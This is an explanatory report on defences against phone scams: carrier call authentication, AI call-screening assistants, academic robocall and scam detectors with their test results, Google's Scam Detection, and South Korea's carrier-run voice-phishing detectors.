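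Even if every phone company obeyed, a scammer with a properly rented number could still get an A. The FCC asks for comment on whether stricter grading would create enough trust to ban carriers from blocking calls with an A or labelling them as spam. Such a ban would spare many honest businesses a wrong label, but it looks risky because it would also take away the carriers' main remaining defence against scammers who call from numbers they are entitled to use.

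Comments on the proposal were due on August 10, 2026, and in early December it was still only a proposal. The FCC has meanwhile pursued related measures. In September it asked for views on a public scorecard that would rate phone companies on how well they protect customers from illegal robocalls, as Keith (2026), in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*, reported. On November 13 it cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace illegal robocalls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

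The upstream rules would take effect no sooner than 12 months after official publication of a final order. If the FCC adopted them this month, phone companies would have until at least December 2027 to comply.

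## Assistants that answer unknown callers

If a carrier lets a call through, software on the phone can answer it before the owner does. Google has offered call screening on Pixel phones since 2018, Apple released its own version with iOS 26 in 2025, and Samsung added one to the Galaxy S26 in 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *A 30 Million Call Loan Scam Hit My Phone Every Day*).

### One call on three phones

Suppose a man calls an 80-year-old woman from a number she has not saved, planning to say he works in her bank's fraud department.

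Automatic screening on a Pixel has three levels. The highest screens every unknown number, the middle one screens suspicious callers and rejects known spam, and the lowest only rejects known spam, according to Android Authority. At the highest level, the phone answers the man's call without ringing, and an automated voice asks who is calling and why. The woman gets a silent notification and can open a live transcript. If the software classifies the call as spam, it hangs up. Otherwise the phone rings and displays his answer, according to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*. At the middle level, the man might reach her without being questioned if he calls from a new number.

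Automatic screening on a Pixel is off until the owner turns it on. Until then, the phone rings and shows a button that hands the call to the assistant, according to 9to5Google. The owner can then tap replies that steer the conversation, such as asking whether the call is urgent or having the caller repeat themselves. Google lists this manual mode as available in ten countries and the automatic mode only in the United States.

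Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists three settings for unknown callers: Never, Ask Reason for Calling, and Silence. Screening is off by default, according to iGeeksBlog's *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26*, so the man's call would ring as usual. If the woman has chosen Ask Reason for Calling, the phone answers silently and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, asks for his name and reason for calling. The phone then rings and shows his reply. She has to judge the reply herself, though a separate setting sends calls to voicemail if her carrier flags them as spam. Silence sends all calls from unsaved numbers to voicemail.

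Apple's screening also has gaps that an owner may not expect. It doesn't work while the phone is roaming, and it turns off for 24 hours after a call to the emergency services, according to Australian Apple News' *Stop scam calls on your iPhone without missing important unknown callers* (2026). The 24-hour pause is sensible because an ambulance crew or hospital may need to call back from an unfamiliar number, but it leaves someone who has called for help after a fall or a break-in with unscreened calls for the next day.

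On a Galaxy phone, the woman needs One UI 8.5 or later, Samsung's version of Android. She has to switch on call screening and then, separately, automatic screening for unknown callers. With both on, the assistant answers the man and transcribes his words, and she accepts or rejects the call as she reads. Samsung notes that the conversation appears even on a locked screen, so a carer nearby could read it too. It also warns that owners may find missed calls they never heard ring, because some callers hang up on the assistant.

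Google's automatic mode differs from the other two because the software can end a call by itself. *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction* (Pandit, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) tested how it made that decision in 2022. The researchers called a Pixel with caller ID showing the numbers of about 200 legitimate businesses, and played an appointment request, a robocall recording or silence. The assistant passed on every call, including the robocalls. They then repeated the test with the 200 numbers that had drawn the most complaints to the FTC. The assistant blocked about 52% of those calls, passed on 32% with a warning and passed on 17% without one. The results were the same whatever the caller said.

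Pandit and colleagues concluded that the software judged calls mainly by their number. If so, the questions helped the owner decide but added little to the automatic filter, which had the same weakness as a carrier's spam label. Google may well have changed this since 2022. Its help page now describes software that decides after the caller responds, but still warns that it can't detect every spam call or robocall.

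### An answer that nobody has checked

All three assistants ask the caller who he is, and none can verify his answer. The woman would read on her screen that somebody from her bank's fraud department is calling, which is what the man wants her to believe. A call from a real bank employee could produce the same text. She has to judge it while the phone rings, which is hard for someone with dementia and impossible for someone whose eyesight is too poor to read the screen.

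Screening may help against cloned-voice calls because the owner reads the caller's words before hearing the voice. If a caller imitates a sobbing daughter, that might give the parent time to call the real daughter. The call to Deborah Del Mastro came from a number with no name attached, so an assistant would probably have screened it. But few parents would decline a call after reading that the caller was holding their child captive.

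Calls from saved contacts skip the questions, so if Del Mastro had saved the daughter's number, a scammer who spoofed it would have skipped them too.

### An assistant that tests the caller

Researchers at Georgia Tech and two other universities in Georgia have built assistants that go further and decide from the conversation whether to let a caller through. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (Pandit, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, RobocallGuard, which asks unknown callers who they are trying to reach. If the caller says the owner's name within 35 seconds, the phone rings and shows a transcript. If not, the assistant hangs up and saves the recording. At the 20-second mark, it also talks over the caller for five seconds. A recorded message usually keeps playing while a person usually stops, so the assistant can label the blocked call as a robocall or a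 human one.

The researchers tested RobocallGuard with calls to a honeypot, a set of phone lines that exist only to attract unwanted calls. They sorted about 8,000 calls into 79 groups of similar messages and played it one recording from each group. RobocallGuard stopped all 79 and labelled 97.8% of robocalls correctly. In a trial with 21 students, every caller who knew the owner's name got through, although two had to say it twice.

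The score was perfect mostly because mass robocalls in 2018 didn't mention the owner's name. Pandit and colleagues acknowledged that a caller who had obtained the name from leaked data would pass. They left such callers out of the test, which therefore didn't cover scammers who pose as a grandchild in trouble.

Their second assistant, RoboHalt, gives callers a harder test. It can ask them to hold for a moment, explain the purpose of the call, name the person they want, repeat something or speak up. It can also make small talk about the weather, ask for more detail or check a name, sometimes deliberately using the wrong one. People can respond to these requests easily, but a recording can't adapt to them. RoboHalt also varies their order and wording at random.

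After each reply, a small machine-learning model or a simple rule judges whether it was appropriate and assigns that judgement a confidence *C* between 0 and 1. The reply then moves a running score towards "human" or "robocaller" by

*w* × log(*C* / (1 − *C*)),

where the weight *w* is 1/3 for the first reply, 2/3 for the second and 1 for any later ones. RoboHalt decides once the score reaches log 19, about 2.94, in either direction, provided that most of the individual judgements agree. Two replies judged with 95% confidence are just enough, because 0.95/0.05 is 19 and the first two weights add up to 1. At 90% confidence, two replies bring the score only to 2.2, so RoboHalt asks a third question. If five replies don't settle the matter, the majority of the judgements does.

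The researchers chose this threshold to aim for a 5% error rate in each direction. Reaching that target requires accurate confidence values, which are hard to get from models trained partly on adapted or artificially expanded data.

RoboHalt is meant to stop recordings, including ones that start with the owner's name or pause when the other side speaks. Pandit and colleagues excluded human callers and AI callers that can hold a conversation, arguing that both would cost scammers too much. Excluding human callers matters a great deal for older adults, because scammers like the men who called Del Mastro could have answered every one of RoboHalt's questions.

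Graduate students played the attackers in most of the tests. All the callers were automated.

| Automated caller | Test calls | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real robocall recordings | 144 | 95% |
| The same recordings, waiting for the assistant to speak first | 144 | 94.5% |
| Randomly chosen replies | 300 | 91% |
| Prepared replies, without the owner's name | 100 | 84% |
| Recordings with the owner's name added | 144 | 87% |
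| Prepared replies, with the owner's name | 100 | 82% |
| Speech recognition, first version | 100 | 33% |
| Speech recognition, faster version | 100 | 4% |

RoboHalt therefore did well against callers that couldn't understand it, but failed almost completely against one that could. One doctoral student built both speech-recognition callers with ordinary commercial services. The student knew how RoboHalt worked, which a scammer might not, but had no language model capable of real conversation. The 84% also seems to leave out a simple trick that another student found and that usually worked. The researchers say a basic check would prevent it.

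To measure false positives, Pandit and colleagues had 40 people make 160 calls on set topics, such as booking an appointment. RoboHalt wrongly blocked 13 of them, or 8.1%. In ten of those, the caller had stayed silent when asked questions. The rate fell to 5% on each person's third and fourth calls, which means it was about 11% on the first two. The higher figure better indicates how often such an assistant would block a nurse or neighbour calling for the first time. The questions took 19 seconds in a typical call and 90 seconds in the longest.

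Nearly 89% of the participants said they would like to use such a system frequently. But they had all played callers, so none had experienced it as the person being called. They also spoke through a web browser instead of a phone line, and only about a quarter were over 50.

### Callers that understand the question

In 2020 Pandit and colleagues wrote that attackers equipped with AI were "not common", though they expected tools like Google's Duplex, which makes calls for its user, to change that. Three years later they still thought AI callers would be too expensive for robocallers, who succeed so rarely that they need to place enormous numbers of calls.

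The cost argument is now much weaker. Companies sell AI voice agents that businesses use for routine sales and follow-up calls, and at least one vendor prepares them for call screening. Dapta's *Designing Voice Agent Prompts for iOS Call Screening* advises customers on how an agent should recognise and respond to Apple's request, and describes screening as "a quality filter, not a blocker". MacRumors' *Get Your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer* expects robocallers to hang up when the phone answers. That is plausible for old-fashioned recordings, but not for an agent prepared for the question.

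Apple's assistant is also far easier to satisfy than RoboHalt. It asks for a name and a reason for the call, and Dapta notes that there is no two-way conversation during screening. It doesn't test whether the caller is a person or a machine, because Apple didn't design it to tell them apart.

Dapta's customers are businesses, so its guide shows what automated callers can do, but not how often scammers use them. The best evidence from the scammers' side is the loan campaign that called Kantra every day for months. YouMail, a company that tracks robocalls, estimated that the campaign placed 30 million calls in March 2026 from at least 20,000 numbers. Kantra describes AI-generated voices with natural pauses and "ums", which left voicemails and did not converse with a screening assistant. Still, the campaign suggests that realistic synthetic speech is already cheap enough for mass calling. Adding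 conversation is easier than it was in 2023, and the research systems ViKing and ScamAgent already do it.

RoboHalt's results show that step would make its blocking much less accurate. Suppose RoboHalt screens 1,000 calls from unknown numbers, half of them robocalls. Against ordinary recordings, it would block 475 robocalls and about 40 legitimate callers, so 92% of the calls it blocked would be robocalls. If every robocaller had the student's faster software, it would block only 20 robocalls and the same 40 legitimate callers, so two out of three blocked calls would be legitimate.

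Harder questions might restore some of that accuracy for a while. Pandit and colleagues suggest altering the assistant's voice in ways that confuse speech recognition software but not people. Even a test that detected every machine would become less useful as legitimate callers automate too. A pharmacy might use a voice agent to say that a prescription is ready, and a clinic might use one to move an appointment.

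Suppose 50 of 100 unknown callers are scammers, and a detector flags every machine caller and no human ones. If 45 of the scammers and one of the legitimate callers are machines, 45 of the 46 flagged calls are scams, a precision of 98%. If 24 more legitimate callers switch to machines, the detector flags 70 calls and its precision falls to 64%, even though it still distinguishes humans from machines perfectly. In both cases, it misses the five human scammers.

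A request for money is better evidence of fraud than a synthetic voice, but a scammer can get past the screening assistant and wait to ask for it until the owner picks up. Only software that keeps listening after that, such as Google's Scam Detection, can use that evidence.

### Fewer interruptions or smaller losses

Blake (2026), in *My favorite iOS 26 feature has banished spam callers*, reports that iPhone owners have noticed far fewer unwanted calls with screening. But Kantra points out that screened calls still disturb the owner when the phone rings to relay the caller's answer.

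Google's evidence is a survey from late 2024 of 609 Pixel owners, 3,086 iPhone owners and 2,426 Samsung owners in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Pixel owners were the most satisfied with their protection from scam calls and felt the most protected. Google attributes this to its call protections as a whole, and to screening most of all. The survey took place before Apple and Samsung released their current assistants. It also measured only how people felt about their protection, so it does not show whether Pixel owners lost less money to scams.

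Neither these sources nor the two studies by Pandit and colleagues, which counted blocked calls, measured money lost. Screening presumably prevents some losses, because a scammer can't defraud someone who never picks up. People who would otherwise answer every call, including some with dementia, have the most to gain. But someone has to turn the feature on for them, and they have to heed what the screen shows.

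For more cautious people, screening could instead increase the risk. In Google's survey data, 60% of Americans said they typically reject or ignore calls from unknown numbers. Someone who used to ignore all of them may now pick up when the transcript seems plausible. That is the purpose of screening when the caller is a doctor, but it also gives a convincing scammer a chance he didn't have before. Whether screening reduces losses overall depends on how many people it makes less likely to answer a scammer and how many it makes more likely to, which satisfaction surveys can't show.

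A randomised trial could test whether call screening reduces scam losses. Suppose 1% of phone owners lose money to a phone scam each year, and screening halves that share. A standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 4,700 people with screening and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If screening prevented only one loss in five, they would need about 35,000 in each group. Google and Apple have more than enough users for either trial, but they would have to ask participants about their losses, because a phone can't detect whether a call ended in fraud. Measuring the amount of money saved would take even more people, since a few very large losses make up most of the total.

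## Google's Scam Detection, which listens during the call

Call screening ends when the owner picks up. Google's Scam Detection then analyses the conversation on the device and sounds an alert if the caller appears to be running a scam.

### From the first ring to the alert

The phone's owner has to turn the feature on, but Google's equivalent for text messages is on by default. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that the settings differ because phones store messages anyway, while speech is more fleeting.

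The phone never monitors calls from saved contacts. It monitors other incoming calls only if they "could potentially be scams", and Google doesn't publish the criteria for deciding that. Exempting contacts keeps family conversations private but, as with call screening, it also exempts a scammer who spoofs a relative's number.

The phone beeps at the start of a monitored call and every few minutes after that, so that both people know the feature is on. On a Pixel 9 or later, Gemini Nano, a Google language model small enough to run on a phone, analyses the conversation. Earlier Pixels use simpler machine-learning models, which did worse in Google's testing. If a scam seems very likely, the phone shows a warning, makes a sound and vibrates. The owner can tap "End call" or "Not a scam", according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*.

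Google says the phone doesn't store the call's audio or a transcript, or send either anywhere. This strongly protects the owner's privacy, but it also means nobody can review a scam call to find out why the software missed it.

As of December 2026, Scam Detection is available on eligible Pixels in 15 markets and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026). The Galaxy S26 series were the first non-Google phones to get it. Samsung's newest foldables also support it, through Samsung's own Phone app. *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports code that points to support for some older Galaxy models, and *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports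 similar signs for Xiaomi phones.

Many older adults will still not have Scam Detection. Google's help page lists only the Pixel 9 and later for countries outside the United States, and it excludes the cheaper 9a and 10a. A Pixel must also have a SIM card from a supported country and be in a supported country.

### The 2024 test and the evidence since

In November 2024, when Scam Detection was in beta in the United States, a journalist and a colleague staged several scam calls for Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024). The phone started monitoring only when the colleague withheld his number. He then posed as a bank employee, asked for $200 in gift cards to release a $500 prize, and pressed for a wire transfer to a foreign bank. No alert appeared, even when the journalist slowly read out a Social Security number. Google then supplied a script it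 was sure would work, which triggered the alert in one of two tries. In the other, the phone missed part of what the colleague said.

Google said it wanted the alert to sound only when a scam was almost certain, because false alarms would teach people to ignore it. By that standard, the colleague wasn't a realistic enough scammer. This is plausible for two journalists acting out a scam, but a few months later Google used a demand for gift cards as its example of what Scam Detection would catch.

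The test involved one caller, a handful of calls and a two-year-old beta version, so it can't show how many scams the feature catches today, and at least one finding is out of date. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a Californian IT professional who got a warning during a call that seemed to come from his bank's real number. He hung up and found no fraudulent charge in his bank's app. On jetstream.blog, a Japanese user also described getting a "Likely scam" alert during a call. These accounts show that the alert can work, but a victim who never got a warning may not know there was anything to report.

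Most of the outside evidence since then comes from work that Google paid for. In February 2025, Leviathan Security Group compared four phones and ranked a Pixel first. The comparison covered features that are on by default, so it probably left out Scam Detection for calls. Leviathan's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025) tested four newer phones over a month. Google (2025) reports that a Pixel again came first and that Leviathan highlighted scam detection as one of Android's strengths.

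A ranking of phones may help a buyer, but judging how far to trust an alert requires precision and recall figures. Google gave neither in its launch post or its Galaxy S26 announcement, and no later independent test seems to have measured them. Google explained how the feature works internally to Android Authority, which promised not to publish the details. The secrecy makes sense because scammers could read the article too, but it also makes Google's claims harder to check.

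### When to sound the alert

Google prefers to be nearly certain that a call is a scam before it warns the user, so the warning comes later. The table shows two invented calls to the same woman, one from a scammer and one from her bank. The score is the estimated probability that the call is a scam. It starts at 20%, on the assumption that one in five monitored calls is a scam.

| Minute | Scam call | Score | Genuine call | Score |
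|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has spoken yet | 20% | Nobody has spoken yet | 20% |
| 1 | Caller says he is from her bank's fraud department | 33% | The same | 33% |
| 2 | Asks about a purchase she doesn't recognise | 43% | The same | 43% |
| 3 | Says her savings are in danger | 69% | Asks her to confirm her date of birth | 60% |
| 5 | Tells her not to discuss it with anyone | 95% | Says the bank has cancelled her card | 23% |
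| 7 | Asks her to move her savings to a "safe" account | 99.7% | Suggests she call the number on her card | 3% |
| 8 | She sends the money | | The call is over | |

At an alert threshold of 50%, the woman gets a warning five minutes before she would pay, but she also gets a false alarm about her real bank. At 90%, she avoids the false alarm and has three minutes. At 99%, the alert comes one minute before the payment, when she is already following instructions. Someone who reads slowly, or who wants to ring a daughter before deciding, may need more than a minute.

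The scores come from multiplying odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Each new statement multiplies the odds of a scam by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often callers say such a thing at that point in a scam than in a legitimate call. The question about the purchase has a ratio of 1.5 because real banks ask it too. The demand for secrecy has a ratio of 8, and the request to move the savings 20. The strongest evidence comes last because the scammer has to build trust before asking for money.

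Which calls the phone monitors also affects the timing. If it monitored every call and only 1% were scams, the odds of a scam would start at 1 to 99. The same scam call would score 42% after the demand for secrecy and wouldn't pass 90% until minute 7. A language model may not do this calculation, but any detector with accurate scores has the same trade-off.

### How language models handle the trade-off

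In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave five large language models transcripts of Chinese phone calls one utterance at a time and had them label the call as fraud or safe after each one. Some transcripts came from real calls on public video sites, and others were synthetic. The synthetic legitimate calls deliberately included words that scammers use.

On the real calls, every model caught at least 98% of the scams with a precision of at least 94%. On the synthetic calls, recall was just as high, but precision fell to 70–77% for four of the five models. One of them, GLM4, caught every synthetic scam but, judging by its scores, also flagged about two in five legitimate calls. In one false alarm, a customer was rebooking a flight and the airline's agent mentioned a payment.

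A detector that checks after every utterance has many chances to raise a false alarm. The flight call had 28 utterances. If a detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each one, independently of the others, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of legitimate calls of that length.

Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait for more. GLM4's precision on synthetic calls rose from 70% to 83%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 76% to 77%. Recall across the models dropped from 98–100% to 90–98%. The warnings also came later. In a call from a fake police officer, the verdict came at the tenth utterance, when the caller asked for the victim's identity card details, instead of at the sixth. A warning then might still save the victim's money but could be too late to protect those details.

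A detector can also work from the sound of the call without a transcript. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, trained one that gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every two seconds. Its F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), was 0.86 after 10 seconds, 0.93 after 20 and 0.97 after a minute. The calls they used to time the software averaged under two minutes, so a minute was more than half of a typical call. Nobody had marked when each scammer first said something suspicious, so the study can't show how quickly the detector reacted.

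Another way to gain time is to predict what the scammer will do next. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) labels each of the scammer's utterances in 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls by its purpose, such as building trust or applying pressure. It then tests whether models can predict that the scammer will try to get personal information or demand money within the next few turns.

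The models predicted requests for information well. For requests within three turns, a model that used only the words of the call had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for random guessing. Average precision summarises the share of alerts that would be correct across all possible alert thresholds. For demands for money, the same model scored 0.56, far better than the 0.03 expected from guessing but much too low for an alert that is supposed to be almost always right. The forecasts also depend on another system having already established that the call is a scam.

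Only 6.4% of the calls reached a demand for money, and in about 36% of those the caller had not first asked for personal information. In kidnapping calls, the caller rarely asked for personal information. A detector triggered only by a request for a bank password could therefore miss a call like the one to Deborah Del Mastro.

### Small models and private conversations

The models Shen and colleagues tested are too large for a phone, so using them would mean sending private conversations to a company's servers. Personal details could be removed first. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this on transcripts of real Chinese calls, replacing names, account numbers and similar details with labels such as "[NAME]" before giving the transcripts to four large models. F1 was 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the original transcripts. When a small model on the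 user's side summarised each call instead, F1 dropped to 0.84 to 0.88, mainly because the large models missed more scams.

Wang and colleagues report that masking removed 100% of the personal details. But they checked this with the same kind of software that did the masking, so the check could miss any name that the masking missed. Masking also leaves the rest of the conversation intact, so a server would still receive what someone said about their debts or illness.

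Google's approach avoids this problem by keeping everything on the phone, but small models do worse at the task. Wang and colleagues also gave the original transcripts to two small models with about four billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Accuracy ranged from 62% to 79%. Google's Gemma 3 caught 98% of the scams, but only 57% of the calls it flagged were scams. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was more often right when it flagged a call, but it missed half of the scams.

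These models weren't trained to detect scams, and such training can make a large difference. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained small models on the task and reduced the average false-positive rate to 0.02, compared with 0.24 for commercial models. The best was a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters, more than twice the size of those that Wang and colleagues tried. Google presumably trained Gemini Nano to detect scams too, so the untrained models' poor results don't show how well it works.

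Much smaller models can give a rough running score. In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four of them to rate the risk in conversations with older adults from 0 to 10 after each exchange. The best, a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters, was off by 1.56 points on average. That might be accurate enough for an on-screen gauge, but in 5 of 40 test cases it was off by at least five points, enough to rate a harmless conversation as a severe risk or the reverse. Another model, Phi-4-mini, sometimes rated harmless conversations 8 or 9.

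The study also has limits that matter for cloned-voice calls. ChatGPT wrote the conversations, which covered investment, charity and tech support scams but not family emergencies. A second language model supplied the "correct" scores, and people reviewed only some of them, so the results mostly measure how closely one model agrees with another.

### Whether test calls resemble real ones

Researchers use synthetic and public calls because privacy rules make real ones hard to get. These calls help researchers compare methods and find typical mistakes, such as the false alarm over the airline payment, but they are a poor guide to how often a detector would be right on an older person's phone.

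Synthetic calls can contain clues that have nothing to do with fraud. Vo and colleagues built a detector that used only the length of each call. Its best version ranked a random scam above a random legitimate call about 86% of the time. Real scams and real calls from a bank may not differ in length in the same way. On a larger set of Mandarin calls, their main detector reached an F1 of only 0.71, even after retraining on them. According to Lee and colleagues, the scam calls in that set are also synthetic, so the result is also weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real calls.

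Recordings of real scam calls may underrepresent convincing scams. People probably post calls online because the scam is obvious or entertaining, and a victim who lost their savings has little reason to publish the conversation. This may help explain why the models that Shen and colleagues tested did so well on real transcripts. Their results also show that synthetic calls aren't always easier to classify, since a researcher can make the legitimate ones as confusing as they like.

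Noise, interruptions and unclear speech in phone audio can cause transcription errors, but these may matter less than one would expect. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 100 Turkish conversations. The models did better with transcripts than with raw audio, and having a native speaker correct the transcripts made little difference. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging for languages with little training data.

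Most of these test sets are also too small to show that false alarms are rare. Vo and colleagues' English test set had 160 legitimate calls. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.9%, at 95% confidence. That is close to the 2% rate at which most warnings were wrong in the earlier example of 10,000 calls. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 legitimate calls without a false alarm.

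Google could run such a test with volunteers who agree to let it keep their recordings. To measure recall, it would also need real scam calls, including ones that succeeded. Banks and police may have some, and Google says it already works with financial institutions to understand current scams.

### Scams in different words

A good test result can go out of date because scammers can change what they say. *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025) used language models to reword scam transcripts while keeping their meaning, which reduced the accuracy of detectors trained on real Korean scam calls by up to 31%. These detectors were conventional machine-learning classifiers, which may depend more on particular words than Gemini Nano does. But *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) cites earlier research in which small edits to scam messages caused large language models to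 make many more mistakes too.

The experiments make rewording look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. A reworded transcript only has to fool the software, whereas a scammer also has to convince the person on the phone and eventually ask for something valuable. The request is harder to disguise than the story around it, so a detector that relies on the request should be harder to fool, though it would warn later in the call.

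Developers can respond by updating the information the detector uses. Chan and Chan had a language model look up confirmed scams and other reference material before classifying a message, which reduced false positives from 17.2% to 3.5%. Their system handles written messages, but the same method could work on call transcripts. Developers can add a new scam to the database without retraining the model, but only after someone has recognised and reported it.

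## South Korea's carrier-run voice phishing detectors

South Korean companies publish figures for their nationwide scam detectors, while Google publishes no error rates for its similar Scam Detection. The three mobile carriers, KT, SK Telecom and LG U+, each offer a detector in a phone app, and Samsung builds one into its Galaxy phones. LG U+ launched first, in November 2024. KT followed in January 2025, and by December 2025 all four companies offered live warnings. The science ministry urged people to use the detectors before the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time*.

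### From the conversation to the warning

KT's software transcribes a call as people speak, and a small language model searches the text for statements related to financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA, describes four models that LG U+ runs on the phone. One detects speech, one transcribes it, one judges whether the conversation is voice phishing, and one looks for synthetic voices. LG U+ trained its system on data from real crimes, which few academic researchers have. It got the data from the police and the National Forensic Service and removed personal details.

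The warnings come in two stages. Samsung's app first labels a call "Suspicious" and then shows a "Warning" if the evidence grows, while KT's levels are "Caution" and "Danger". Two stages ease the trade-off between early and reliable alerts, because the app can show a mild notice early and a stronger one when there is more evidence. The mild notice would still appear during some genuine calls from banks, and someone with dementia may not understand the difference between the two.

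Kim reports in *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* that Samsung's detector is on by default on phones with One UI 8.0 or later. It analyses only calls from unknown numbers. KT's detector works on any Android phone, whatever the carrier, but the owner has to install two separate apps. For an older person with nobody to help, having to install them probably matters more than any difference in accuracy between the two detectors.

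In July 2025 KT added a check, absent from Google's detector, in which the phone compares the caller's voice with voiceprints of known phone scammers. A voiceprint is a set of voice measurements that nobody can turn back into speech, and KT made these from recordings supplied by the National Forensic Service. South Korean law treats voiceprints as sensitive data, so KT would ordinarily have needed the scammers' consent (이데일리, *범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다*, 2026). Regulators exempted KT and later extended the exemption to the other two carriers and Samsung. By September 2026 phones had given 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026).

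The number of correct alerts can't be determined from that total, but the number of false ones can't exceed it. KT alone analysed roughly 27 million calls between August and December 2025. If it ran the voice check on all of them, fewer than one call in 4,000 was falsely matched, even if every alert was wrong. The check can recognise only people whose voices investigators already have, so it is suited to catching gangs that use the same callers for months but can't detect a new recruit.

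KT and LG U+ also warn about synthetic voices. LG U+ detected more than 5,500 manipulated voices within a month of launching this feature, according to the web version of GSMA's case study on the company, *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*. The case study doesn't report how many of these voices came from scam calls and how many from legitimate automated calls.

KT released version 3.0 on November 4, 2026. It also analyses the speed and tone of speech and shows users why a call was flagged as dangerous, according to 차 (2026), in *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*. The explanation may be the more useful addition, because users can check a reason such as "the caller asked you to move money" against what they just heard. KT's announcement, as 차 reports it, includes no accuracy figure for the new version.

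The ministry says that all four companies analyse calls on the phone itself. LG U+ can still detect scams this way, but in 2026 it began collecting original call audio from the phones of users who agree, to train better models, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화*. Until then it had trained only on transcripts.

### Alerts that reach the bank

A warning on a screen helps only if the victim acts on it, so the carriers have begun to share alerts with banks. KT arranged to send its alerts to K-Bank from April 2025. A month later it signed an agreement with the Korea Federation of Banks to feed the alerts into banks' fraud detection systems. Under that plan, when the phone detects a suspicious call, the bank monitors the customer's account and blocks withdrawals if necessary, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025).

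The carrier can detect a suspicious call, while the bank sees an unusual transfer but not the call that led to it. Suppose one in 500 unusual transfers is a scam, and a call alert is 1,000 times more common before a scam transfer than before an honest one. The alert then raises the probability of a scam from 0.2% to about 67%, which is enough to justify phoning the customer. A wrong alert does more harm when the bank acts on it, because it could delay someone's rent payment.

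Banks need the alert early because scammers often move stolen money to another account or into cryptocurrency before the bank freezes the first account. *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대…"송금 전 차단 체계로 바꿔야* (최, 2026) reports that banks froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but the share of stolen money that victims got back fell from 35.9% to 26.3%. An alert during the call could reach the bank before any money leaves.

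The evidence that sharing information works is limited but encouraging. In a two-week test with SK Telecom, the bank IBK stopped 26 cases and about 590 million won in losses, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Applies AI Voice Phishing Detection Service to A.Dot and Banks*. SK Telecom's system combined call patterns with suspicious messages and identity checks, so the result can't be credited to conversation analysis. A government platform also lets banks, carriers and investigators share suspicious numbers and accounts. They exchanged 463,000 items between October 2025 and July 2026, which the government estimates prevented 66.4 billion won in losses, according to 박 (2026), *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓*.

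A bill before the National Assembly would make banks compensate voice phishing victims even when the bank did nothing wrong, and the banks want carriers to share the cost. The carriers' association replies that its members can't see customers' accounts and that inspecting calls would amount to illegal wiretapping, according to 안 (2026), in *통신업계 "보이스피싱 배상책임?⋯통신사가 불법 감청하란 얘기*. The point about accounts is fair, but the wiretapping argument applies to monitoring in the network and is weaker against apps that already analyse calls on the owner's phone.

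### What KT means by "accuracy"

KT has published the most figures. For its detector's first two months, it reported 90.3% accuracy on 1,528 calls flagged at either warning level. It confirmed 392 of them, about a quarter, as phishing because the number was on a police blacklist or the caller was impersonating a prosecutor or police officer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. For 2025, KT reported 46.8 million analysed calls, about 3,000 prevented scams and accuracy that reached 97.2% in the last quarter.

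KT's 97.2% figure must measure something other than the share of calls the software judged correctly, although most readers would take it to mean that. If the software had been right on 97.2% of calls all year and its mistakes were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged 2.8% of 46.8 million calls, or about 1.3 million, against 3,000 real scams. Only about one warning in 440 would have been right, and hardly anyone would have kept the app.

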